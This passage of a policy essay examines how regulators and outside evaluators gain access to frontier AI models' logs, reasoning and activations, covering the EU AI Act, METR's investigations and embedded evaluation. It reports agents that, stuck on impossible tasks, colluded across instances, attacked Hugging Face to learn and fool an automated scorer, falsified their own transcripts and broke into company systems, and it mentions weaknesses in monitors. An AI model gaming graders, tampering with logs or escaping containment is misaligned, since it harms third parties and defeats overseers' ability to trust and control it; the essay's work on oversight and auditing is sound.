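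The laboratory's internal report on the incident will often contain the answer to (c) anyway. If the laboratory wrote the report before any demand, the report is a document, like the logs. Involving the legal department may not protect it from disclosure. In *Akzo Nobel v. Commission* (2010), the Court of Justice held that advice from a company's in-house lawyers has no legal privilege in the Commission's competition investigations, and the same could well apply here.

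### Enforcement since August 2026

The AI Office sent its first formal requests on 24 August, three weeks after its powers took effect. Mätzler notes in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that they were titled "Simple request for information". If a developer ignores one, the Commission can send a second request and then fine the developer for not replying, according to Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*.

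The Commission asked developers of the most advanced models how they stop people or an AI system from stealing a model. It also asked how they monitor a model's use after release and how much access they give outside evaluators. Separately, it asked more than 30 companies about copyright. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner in charge, did not name the recipients at first, but in October she confirmed that they included OpenAI, Anthropic and several Chinese companies, according to Inside IT's *EU will von OpenAI und Anthropic Klarheit über KI-Risiken* (2026).

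Constantin (2026) reports in *‘AI must remain under human direction’* that OpenAI and Anthropic had already voluntarily handed over documents about their agent incidents, but that the AI Office considered the documents insufficient. In November the Commission asked both companies for more. Uuk (2026) reports in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* that it asked how many incidents there had been, where they had affected the EU, and how the companies had changed their safety practices. It also asked about reports that new models are becoming harder to monitor.

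Written replies to that last question may be impossible to compare, because the developers' own figures on monitorability come from different tests. Evaluators with access to the system state could run the same test on both companies' models. The Act's scientific panel discussed monitorability at a special meeting on 9 October, according to the European Commission.

The Commission does not appear to have used Article 92 yet. Its spokesperson said it had "only sent requests for information" to OpenAI and Anthropic, as Stanciuc reported on 6 December, and there is no public sign of an access decision against any other developer. The Commission is reportedly preparing formal investigations, but opening them would not by itself involve an access order. Under the July regulation, it can order access before or after opening proceedings.

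The EU has obtained access to at least one model by agreement. The Next Web reported that the EU asked Anthropic for access to Mythos, a model with exceptional hacking ability, for months before the company agreed in June. If the Article 92 power had been in force, the Commission could have set a deadline.

Staffing may explain some of the caution. Stan (2026) put the responsible unit at 36 people in July, in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*. Virkkunen had earlier told the European Parliament that the AI Office had more than 140 staff, over 40 of them in its AI safety unit (Pisonero Hernández, *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office*). McNeil reports that the office was adding 38 people at the end of July. These figures probably count different groups at different times, but all are small compared with the workforces of the companies the office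 supervises. The chairs who led the drafting of the EU's code on AI safety wanted 100 people in the safety unit alone.

The office also has outside help, including a scientific panel of 60 experts and a lead scientific adviser on model testing. It has opened a confidential channel for whistleblowers, according to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026). The channel may prove as useful as more staff, because employees can tell the office which logs and probes exist, and it needs to know that to request them precisely.

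In November, several civil-society groups and researchers urged EU leaders to follow up the Commission's requests with evaluations and, if necessary, removal from the market. Their main argument, as Uuk summarises it, is that the Act's most demanding duties depend on developers' own declarations. They are right that further questionnaires would do little to fix this.

### Does the Act reach a model that nobody can buy?

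The biggest legal obstacle to using Article 92 after the summer's incidents is that they happened during testing. The Future of Life Institute's *Article 92*, an annotated copy of the text, quotes the Act's definition of a general-purpose model, which excludes models "used for research, development or prototyping activities before they are placed on the market". Article 92 doesn't apply to models that this definition excludes.

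Barry Scannell, a partner at the law firm William Fry, told Euronews that the Act "very clearly doesn't apply to the development and testing activity" (*EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents*, 2026). An unnamed Commission official replied that the Act becomes enforceable once a model escapes its test environment and affects the EU market, according to Bot Mutiny's summary of the article, *EU AI Office Sends Information Requests to OpenAI and Anthropic* (2026). The Commission compares this to a virus escaping from a laboratory.

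Scannell has the better reading of the word "market". Placing a model on the market means supplying it commercially, and an agent that breaks into a network has not been supplied to anyone. The Commission could point out that the research exemption does not cover "testing in real world conditions", but the Act uses that phrase for planned trials, not accidents.

The Commission has stronger arguments that don't depend on the escape. Article 55 requires developers of the most capable models to assess and reduce systemic risks that may stem from a model's "development" as well as its sale or use. A developer with a model on the EU market would find it hard to argue that its laboratory practices fall entirely outside the Act. Stanciuc reports that the Commission may treat the incidents as failures of risk assessment during internal research. The exemption also covers only the period before release.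 Stan reports that the models that attacked Hugging Face included OpenAI's flagship, Sol. If Sol was already on sale in the EU when it escaped, the exemption would not cover it.

One of the Act's recitals, which explain the law but do not bind courts, suggests that a company has not placed a model on the market if the model's use is purely internal, is not essential to a product or service for others, and does not affect people's rights. A laboratory whose unreleased model writes the software behind its chatbot would have difficulty meeting the second condition. A laboratory that uses the model only to study new training methods might meet all three, and the AI Office could then be unable to inspect the company's most capable model. The Commission can still use Article 91 to ask how the company manages risks from the models it does sell, but only a court can settle how far the Commission's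 powers extend.

### What the Code of Practice asks for

Developers can also give outsiders access without an order. The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI is a voluntary way to show compliance with the Act, and its safety and security chapter covers the most capable models. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Mistral and OpenAI have signed the code. Christoph names Meta as the most prominent developer that has not.

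The *Safety & Security Chapter*, as reproduced by the Future of Life Institute, requires signatories to have qualified independent evaluators test a model for systemic risks before its release. After release, signatories must give an adequate number of independent evaluators free access to keep testing it.

| | Code, before release | Code, after release | Article 92 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chain-of-thought | As appropriate | If available | Yes, on the most natural reading |
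| Activations | As appropriate | Not listed | Yes, on the most natural reading |
| Version with fewest safeguards | As appropriate | Yes | Probably |
| Weights | Not listed | Only if the developer chooses | Yes |
| Who picks the evaluators | The developer | The developer, using published criteria | The Commission |

The code suggests giving evaluators at least 20 business days before release to test a model for most systemic risks, with enough computing power to repeat their tests. If researchers test a model after release, the developer may not retaliate against them for publishing their findings, provided they follow rules on matters such as user data and security. The developer normally can't delay publication by more than 30 business days. Developers may not train their models on test runs without the evaluators' express permission.

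The exceptions are broad. A developer can skip outside evaluation if its model is "similarly safe or safer" than one already assessed, or if it searched early and failed to find qualified evaluators. The words "as appropriate" also allow the developer to decide that an evaluator doesn't need access to activations. An evaluator who disagrees has no right to insist, and may be reluctant to object if they want more work from the developer.

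The AI Office can check how developers use this discretion. Its August requests asked developers what access they give outside evaluators, and under Article 91 it can ask for the evaluators' reports and for a developer's reasons for withholding activations from them. If those reasons are poor, the Office has grounds to conclude that the information is insufficient and to demand the activations itself.

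## METR's 2026 investigations: access by agreement and the case for audit rights

The European Commission has the power to inspect a model's internal states but does not appear to have used it. So far, outsiders have seen a frontier developer's raw reasoning logs mainly when the developer agreed to show them. In July and August 2026, OpenAI let two researchers from the evaluation group METR and one from the AI safety organisation Redwood Research into its offices to study the agents that had broken into Hugging Face. They published their findings on 26 August in METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026).

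OpenAI had been testing how well its agents could exploit known flaws in software. Some of the tasks were unintentionally impossible, and agents that got stuck looked for ways to cheat. About 1,200 agents that OpenAI had meant to keep apart found one another and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face, which ran from 11 to 13 July. Roughly 95 per cent of the attackers were copies of an unreleased research model, and the rest were GPT-5.6 Sol. The EU's research exemption could therefore cover most of them, even if Sol was already on sale.

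### Six days at OpenAI

On 29 July METR and OpenAI agreed on seven questions, including what the agents had done, how they had reasoned, and whether they had concealed their actions. The researchers planned to stay for two days. OpenAI invited them back twice in August, after their drafts raised questions about the data and pointed out gaps in it. METR took no payment, but it used free access to OpenAI's models worth about $400,000.

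The researchers received the agents' messages and about 1,300 transcripts, each recording one agent's actions and its raw chain-of-thought. They also spoke at some length with nine OpenAI researchers. For the first two visits, they had only about 285 transcripts, which OpenAI picked by searching for signs of the intrusion. For the third, OpenAI searched for every agent that had used the main message board and supplied 1,196 transcripts, some of them duplicates.

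METR then tested whether its set of transcripts was complete. It took 100 messages at random and looked for the transcript in which an agent had written each one. It concluded that the agents in its transcripts had produced well over 95 per cent of the relevant messages. Courts and regulators could also use one record to check whether a company has left something out of another. But both records came from OpenAI, and METR had to trust OpenAI's statement that it had not edited the transcripts. Brundage and colleagues reserve the highest of their four levels of audit assurance for audits that can rule out significant deception by the company, and consider the top two levels unachievable for now.

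Under the agreement, METR could not assess OpenAI's safeguards, its response to the breach, or how training had produced the behaviour. It also could not examine events after 13 July, when agents compromised some of OpenAI's own systems. California's lawsuit depends largely on how OpenAI contained its agents, so METR's report answers few of the state's questions. According to The Decoder, METR had said that a full investigation, which would trace misbehaviour to particular training runs, could take weeks or months.

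OpenAI could also redact any non-public information from the published report. METR's private version quoted more than 100 passages of raw chain-of-thought. OpenAI limited the public version to 30 and had METR paraphrase others, citing its intellectual property. It also removed some figures and some details of how it trained and used the research model. METR stated that OpenAI had redacted nothing else important to METR's conclusions.

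### Why the agents attacked

METR concluded that the agents had attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the test's automated scorer worked, rather than to steal an answer key. The agents had already found a way to work out the answers. But they had inferred from a published paper about the test that the scorer would read their transcripts and fail any agent that had obtained its answer improperly, and they wanted to fool that check. METR understands that OpenAI had never implemented the check.

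Hugging Face's server records could show which files the agents had opened, but not this explanation, which comes from their chains-of-thought and their messages to one another. The messages are probably the better evidence, because other agents acted on them by accepting assignments and reporting results. METR could therefore trace a plan from one agent's message to what another agent did. The explanation also fits the circumstances, since agents that already had the answers would have had little use for an answer key.

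METR could not confirm the motive by experimenting on the main model, because OpenAI had deactivated and encrypted it and said that its own researchers could not use it either. One obvious test would have been to give the model an accurate description of the scorer and see whether it still attacked. For the same reason, METR could not measure how faithful the model's reasoning was or recreate its activations. A court or regulator with the power to order new runs could still do both, as long as OpenAI keeps the weights.

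METR found that agents had also falsified entries in at least 96 transcripts, about 7 per cent of the total, to make it look as though they had run a different command. All of these changes were small and obvious tests, but METR could not rule out subtler ones. Courts usually trust routine computer logs because they are not written to mislead a reader. These agents believed that a scorer would read their transcripts, so a party relying on such a log should have to show that the agent could not alter it.

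Many of the transcripts were millions of tokens long, so METR gave most of the reading to copies of GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models that had taken part in the attack. These AI analysts missed data, invented differences between two sets of transcripts, and tended to adopt the viewpoint of the agent they were reading about. In one case, an agent had used stolen credentials to submit malicious code under an innocent description, and the analyst's summary did not make clear that this was deceptive. METR checked what it could by hand but admitted that it had relied substantially on these analysts.

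The finding about motive is convincing as an explanation and would help an investigator. An expert who presented it in court would face hard questions under Rule 702, because she could not say how often the AI analysts had been wrong. OpenAI's liability for the intrusion may not depend on motive. The motive matters more for prevention, since it suggests that developers should check for impossible tasks before they run a test.

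### What Anthropic's public report left out

METR's next case shows more directly what outsiders miss when they can read only what a company publishes. In August 2026 Anthropic produced a report on the risks from its models, in an internal version and a redacted public one. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed the internal version for METR in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*.

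They thought Anthropic was probably right that the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned models was low as of July, but mainly because the models' capabilities were limited rather than because Anthropic's safeguards or training were good. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". Examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public version led them to think that its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

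A careful reader of the public report would therefore have trusted Anthropic's monitoring too much, even if every sentence in the report was true. This is a strong argument for giving outsiders access to unpublished material. But the public still cannot see the examples and has to trust METR's description of their effect. For this assessment, METR's reviewers also relied only on a document that Anthropic wrote and did not inspect the monitoring system.

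In November, with much deeper access than before, METR published two more reports on how far AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but thought they might already have crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold. The companion report, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it was removing information that could help other developers move faster.

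| | OpenAI, August | Anthropic, October | Anthropic, November |
|---|---|---|---|
| What METR saw | Transcripts, messages and staff | The internal risk report | The internal report and extensive other data |
| The company's power over publication | Redaction | Redaction and veto | Redaction |
| How the company used it | Limited quotations and withheld training details | No redactions | Redacted most of the key evidence |

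Neither company stopped METR from publishing its conclusions, some of which were critical. But a veto can still matter, because readers cannot tell whether a company has used it to block other reviews. The deeper access in November also came with heavier redactions. A company that shows evaluators its most valuable secrets will want to redact more of what they publish.

An evaluator's wish to be invited back may affect a report as much as any redaction. METR wrote that worry about discouraging other developers from inviting investigators had influenced its judgement calls during drafting and redaction at OpenAI, though it stood by its conclusions. Few auditors would be so candid, and even honest auditors would face this problem because the company decides whether there will be another investigation.

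Voluntary access can still reveal facts that the company had missed. In July, Anthropic searched about 141,000 transcripts and found three incidents in which its models had got into other organisations' systems. While assembling transcripts for METR in August, it noticed a set that this search had missed, and found a fourth incident from January. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports that the company then widened its search to about 481 million transcripts and found no other case as serious.

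### From a visit to embedded evaluation

Several developers have now promised outsiders longer access through embedded evaluations. In these evaluations, qualified outside evaluators get employee-like access to a company's internal models, systems, staff and documents over an extended period, according to the European Commission's *Call for participants*, which the AI Office published on 27 November 2026. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed his company to embedded evaluations in September, and Sam Altman did the same for OpenAI.

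Apollo Research, which tests whether models covertly work against their developers, makes the case for embedded evaluators in *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026). Until recently, outsiders often tested only the final version of a model, shortly before its release. The Hugging Face attack happened much earlier in development, so those tests could not have caught it.

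In an early trial in March 2026, one METR employee spent three weeks trying to defeat some of the systems Anthropic uses to monitor its own agents. METR found several previously unknown weaknesses, according to *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026), a white paper from the research organisation GovAI. One weakness could have made Anthropic's system mislabel its agents' activity and so monitor much less of it. METR considered this flaw very hard to spot without knowing Anthropic's infrastructure, so remote testing would probably have missed it.

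Evaluators and companies disagree about the terms of access. The AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter with more than 100 signatories, sets out five conditions: independence, a range of evaluators and viewpoints, transparency, protection from retaliation, and access equal to that of highly privileged employees. On 16 November OpenAI signed agreements with four organisations, including METR and Apollo. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) quotes the terms and welcomes the agreements, but argues that they fall short of the employee-level access Altman had promised.

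| Term | AI Evaluator Forum | Charnock and colleagues | Apollo's agreement with OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scope | Systems, serious incidents and company practices | At least monitoring, limits on agents, and alignment | Four claims about whether models subvert their developer |
| Access | Equal to senior staff who do similar risk work | The same, with reasons for any refusal | Selected models, training data, records and staff |
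| Redaction | Time-limited, for listed interests such as privacy and security | Narrow, and the evaluator says whether it matters | Can cover key evidence, but not just because a finding is unfavourable |

In *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026), Apollo Research prefers to define an evaluation's scope by the specific claims a developer makes about its own safety, which evaluators then try to verify or disprove. At OpenAI, for example, a team of six will spend four months testing claims including that training did not reward subversion and that monitors could detect the reasoning behind it. This approach produces clear answers, but evaluators who test only the developer's claims may never examine a problem the developer has made no claim about, so they should also be free to add questions.

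Refusals are harder to settle. Charnock and colleagues want a developer to grant every request for information unless it has a specific reason to refuse, and to tell the evaluator that reason. That would be an improvement, but an evaluator who thinks the reason is bad can do little except complain or leave, whereas in a lawsuit a judge would decide. The AI Office has asked experts how to resolve disputes over the scope of an evaluation, and it could offer to decide them itself.

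Apollo's agreement also restricts what it can publish from conversations with staff. Suppose an engineer tells Apollo that a monitor was switched off in June. Apollo can publish this only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm it, Apollo may say so and explain how the refusal limits its conclusions. Some check is reasonable, since one employee may be mistaken, but this one gives OpenAI a say over the kind of evidence that employee-like access is supposed to produce. A prosecutor, by contrast, could question the engineer under oath without needing OpenAI's confirmation.

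Charnock and colleagues recommend publishing detailed reports at least every quarter and taking serious unresolved concerns to the company's board. They also mention exit clauses that would let a developer withdraw before an evaluator publishes its findings. Such a clause would defeat most of their other recommendations, because a company would be most tempted to use it when the findings were bad. At a minimum, the evaluator should be free to announce that the company withdrew.

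### Who counts as independent

Under the Forum's conditions, a frontier developer may not own or govern an evaluator, do other significant business with it, or make payment depend on its findings. Goodfire, one of the four organisations working with OpenAI, shows how hard it is to apply such a rule. Its researchers will analyse the internals of OpenAI's models, so its agreement is the one most clearly concerned with activations. But the main audience for its findings is OpenAI's own staff, and Mowshowitz thinks the arrangement looks a lot like contract work. He also cites a report that OpenAI had considered buying the company for more than $5 billion. Goodfire's work may improve OpenAI's models considerably, but regulators should not treat it as an independent audit.

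Critics also doubt the independence of other evaluators. *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation* (Bak-Coleman, 2026) argues that many of the Forum's twelve member organisations share funders and staff with one another and with the AI industry. *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2* (Bak-Coleman, 2026) objects that the employment check in AEF-1, the Forum's detailed standard, misses recent jobs, past consulting and pending job offers, and that the standard does nothing about evaluators who soften a report to secure future access.

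Shared funders do not show that any particular finding is wrong, and METR's reports on Anthropic were not flattering. The objection about future access is much stronger, because METR has described the same pressure in its own work. Longer cooling-off periods and better disclosure would not remove that pressure, but it would largely disappear if someone other than the developer chose the evaluators and guaranteed their access, as the Commission can under Article 92.

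### How much access an audit needs

A company that refuses to show auditors its model's activations may offer something else, such as more queries. Casper, Ezell and colleagues argued in 2024 that black-box access is not enough for a rigorous audit, partly because auditors with access to the internals can attack a model more effectively and investigate why it behaves as it does. In *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026) measured how much difference access to the internals makes to three kinds of audit.

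The researchers start with models for which they already know the right answer, such as whether a reply is a lie. They train a probe to act as the auditor and vary three resources: how deep its access to the model goes, how many queries or transcripts it has, and how large it is, as a proxy for computing power. After testing every combination, they draw lines connecting those that perform equally well. If a line connects a combination with more access and less data to one with less access and more data, the auditor can trade access for data.

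For lie detection, they used four language models with public weights. In some transcripts, the model had instructions to deceive the user about whether a statement was true. The score is the chance that the probe rates a random lie as more suspicious than a random honest reply, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. On average:

- With 3,000 transcripts but no activations, the probe scored 0.90.
- With only 100 transcripts and activations from one layer, it scored 0.92.
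- With 3,000 transcripts and that one layer, it scored 0.98.

One layer of activations was therefore worth slightly more than thirty times as many transcripts. More layers or a much larger probe added almost nothing. This gives the two sides room to negotiate, because the developer could record that one layer itself and keep the weights. For a model with 80 layers and 8,192 numbers per layer, one layer's activations for 100 transcripts of 2,000 tokens come to about 3.3 gigabytes, compared with 262 for all the layers. Those activations might still reveal what users had written, so the auditor would need to protect them.

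The second audit measured whether a model treats two groups differently. More queries and a larger probe helped much more than access to the internals, because the gap is a difference between average outputs, which the auditor can already see. For the loan applicant, this supports testing paired applications over examining activations. The third audit looked for a developer that answers a query with the model's response to a different input. Access to the internals helped most there, and an auditor who saw only the model's yes-or-no prediction did no better than chance, however many queries they made.

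These results support the 2024 argument for audits that look for deception or tampering and weaken it for audits that measure outcomes. They don't address the whole argument, because Goyal and colleagues did not test whether access helps an auditor attack or retrain a model. Goyal and colleagues cite an experiment in which a team with a model's weights and training data found its hidden objective, while a team that could only query the model did not.

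The lie-detection scores also fell sharply on new kinds of lies. With full access and the most data, probes averaged 0.99 on the kind of lie they were trained on but 0.67 on others, and for some kinds more access lowered the scores. An auditor who had trained a probe on models instructed to lie might easily have missed what the agents at OpenAI were doing. The fairness and tampering tests used small models and artificial data, so their figures are a poor basis for fixed legal limits, but a regulator could have a developer's models tested in the same way before deciding what access to demand.

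### Guarding weights and secrets

Developers worry that an evaluator could leak the weights. On-site evaluation addresses this concern fairly well, because the weights never have to leave the building. Charnock and colleagues argue that it can be safer than remote testing, where an attacker might steal an evaluator's login details. The company can supply the computers, log what evaluators do, and check anything they want to take away.

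It is harder to stop evaluators from remembering what they learn. They may overhear a conversation about a training method, and no search at the door can find that. Other industries have dealt with similar risks in several ways:

- Companies planning a merger put sensitive information in a clean room, an isolated physical or digital space that logs access and from which nobody can remove material.
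- Inspectors from the European Central Bank work in a lockable office at the bank, with read-only access to its systems.
- International nuclear inspectors visit agreed points in a facility. The state's representatives may accompany them, and the state must consent to each inspector.
- Some senior American bank examiners may not take paid work from a bank they have supervised for one year afterwards.

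Vetting and cooling-off periods would answer much of the concern about competitors. Charnock and colleagues point out that a developer's own engineers know far more than inspectors do and may be able to move directly to a rival. But some protections would weaken the evaluation. Engineers will speak less freely if a company escort is listening, and the Forum asks for candid one-to-one conversations. A company could also use a right to reject individual inspectors to keep out the most capable ones. It should be able to object to an inspector for a stated security reason, but someone else should decide whether the reason is good.

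Cost is a weaker objection for the largest developers. Evaluations take time from engineers, lawyers and security staff, but standard contracts and a single contact would reduce the burden. OpenAI said the Hugging Face incident itself had caused great cost and delays to its research. The shortage of qualified evaluators is a more serious objection, since a team working inside one company cannot examine another at the same time.

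Evaluators also create records that a company's legal opponents can demand. A federal court ordered the bank Capital One to hand over a consultant's report on a data breach. California could similarly seek METR's private report to OpenAI, which contains about 100 passages of raw reasoning. A judge could issue a protective order limiting who reads it, but OpenAI would probably struggle to withhold it entirely. Charnock and colleagues acknowledge that voluntary evaluation can therefore expose well-intentioned companies while shielding those that refuse to take part.

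### Turning an invitation into a right

That unfairness is a good reason to make evaluation compulsory. Most of the inspections that advocates cite as models are already required by law. American statutes and regulations let officials into banks, nuclear plants and slaughterhouses whether or not the owner agrees.

Illinois has taken a step in this direction. Charnock and colleagues report that its SB 315 requires large frontier developers to hire a third party every year to audit their compliance with the law, whose requirements include publishing a safety framework. California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act rely instead on developers' own reports. But under the Illinois law the developer still hires the auditor, and an audit of compliance with a framework may not require anyone to read a chain-of-thought or record an activation.

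A stronger law could give approved evaluators a right to enter after a serious incident, inspect the logs and run the model that caused it. Such a right would have let METR test the motive it inferred at OpenAI. Under the law, a regulator should choose the evaluators or approve them from a list, and charge developers a fee that does not depend on the findings. Brundage and colleagues propose that a non-profit body oversee the auditors. The government would approve the body's standards, and the body could withdraw an auditor's accreditation.

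Developers would still need protection for real secrets. They could redact a published report, but an official should see the full version and decide whether each redaction is justified. In the United States, the law should let a developer take an objection to a judge before it faces a penalty for refusing, as *Patel* requires. Voluntary evaluations could continue alongside this right, and companies might offer better terms if refusing no longer kept evaluators out.
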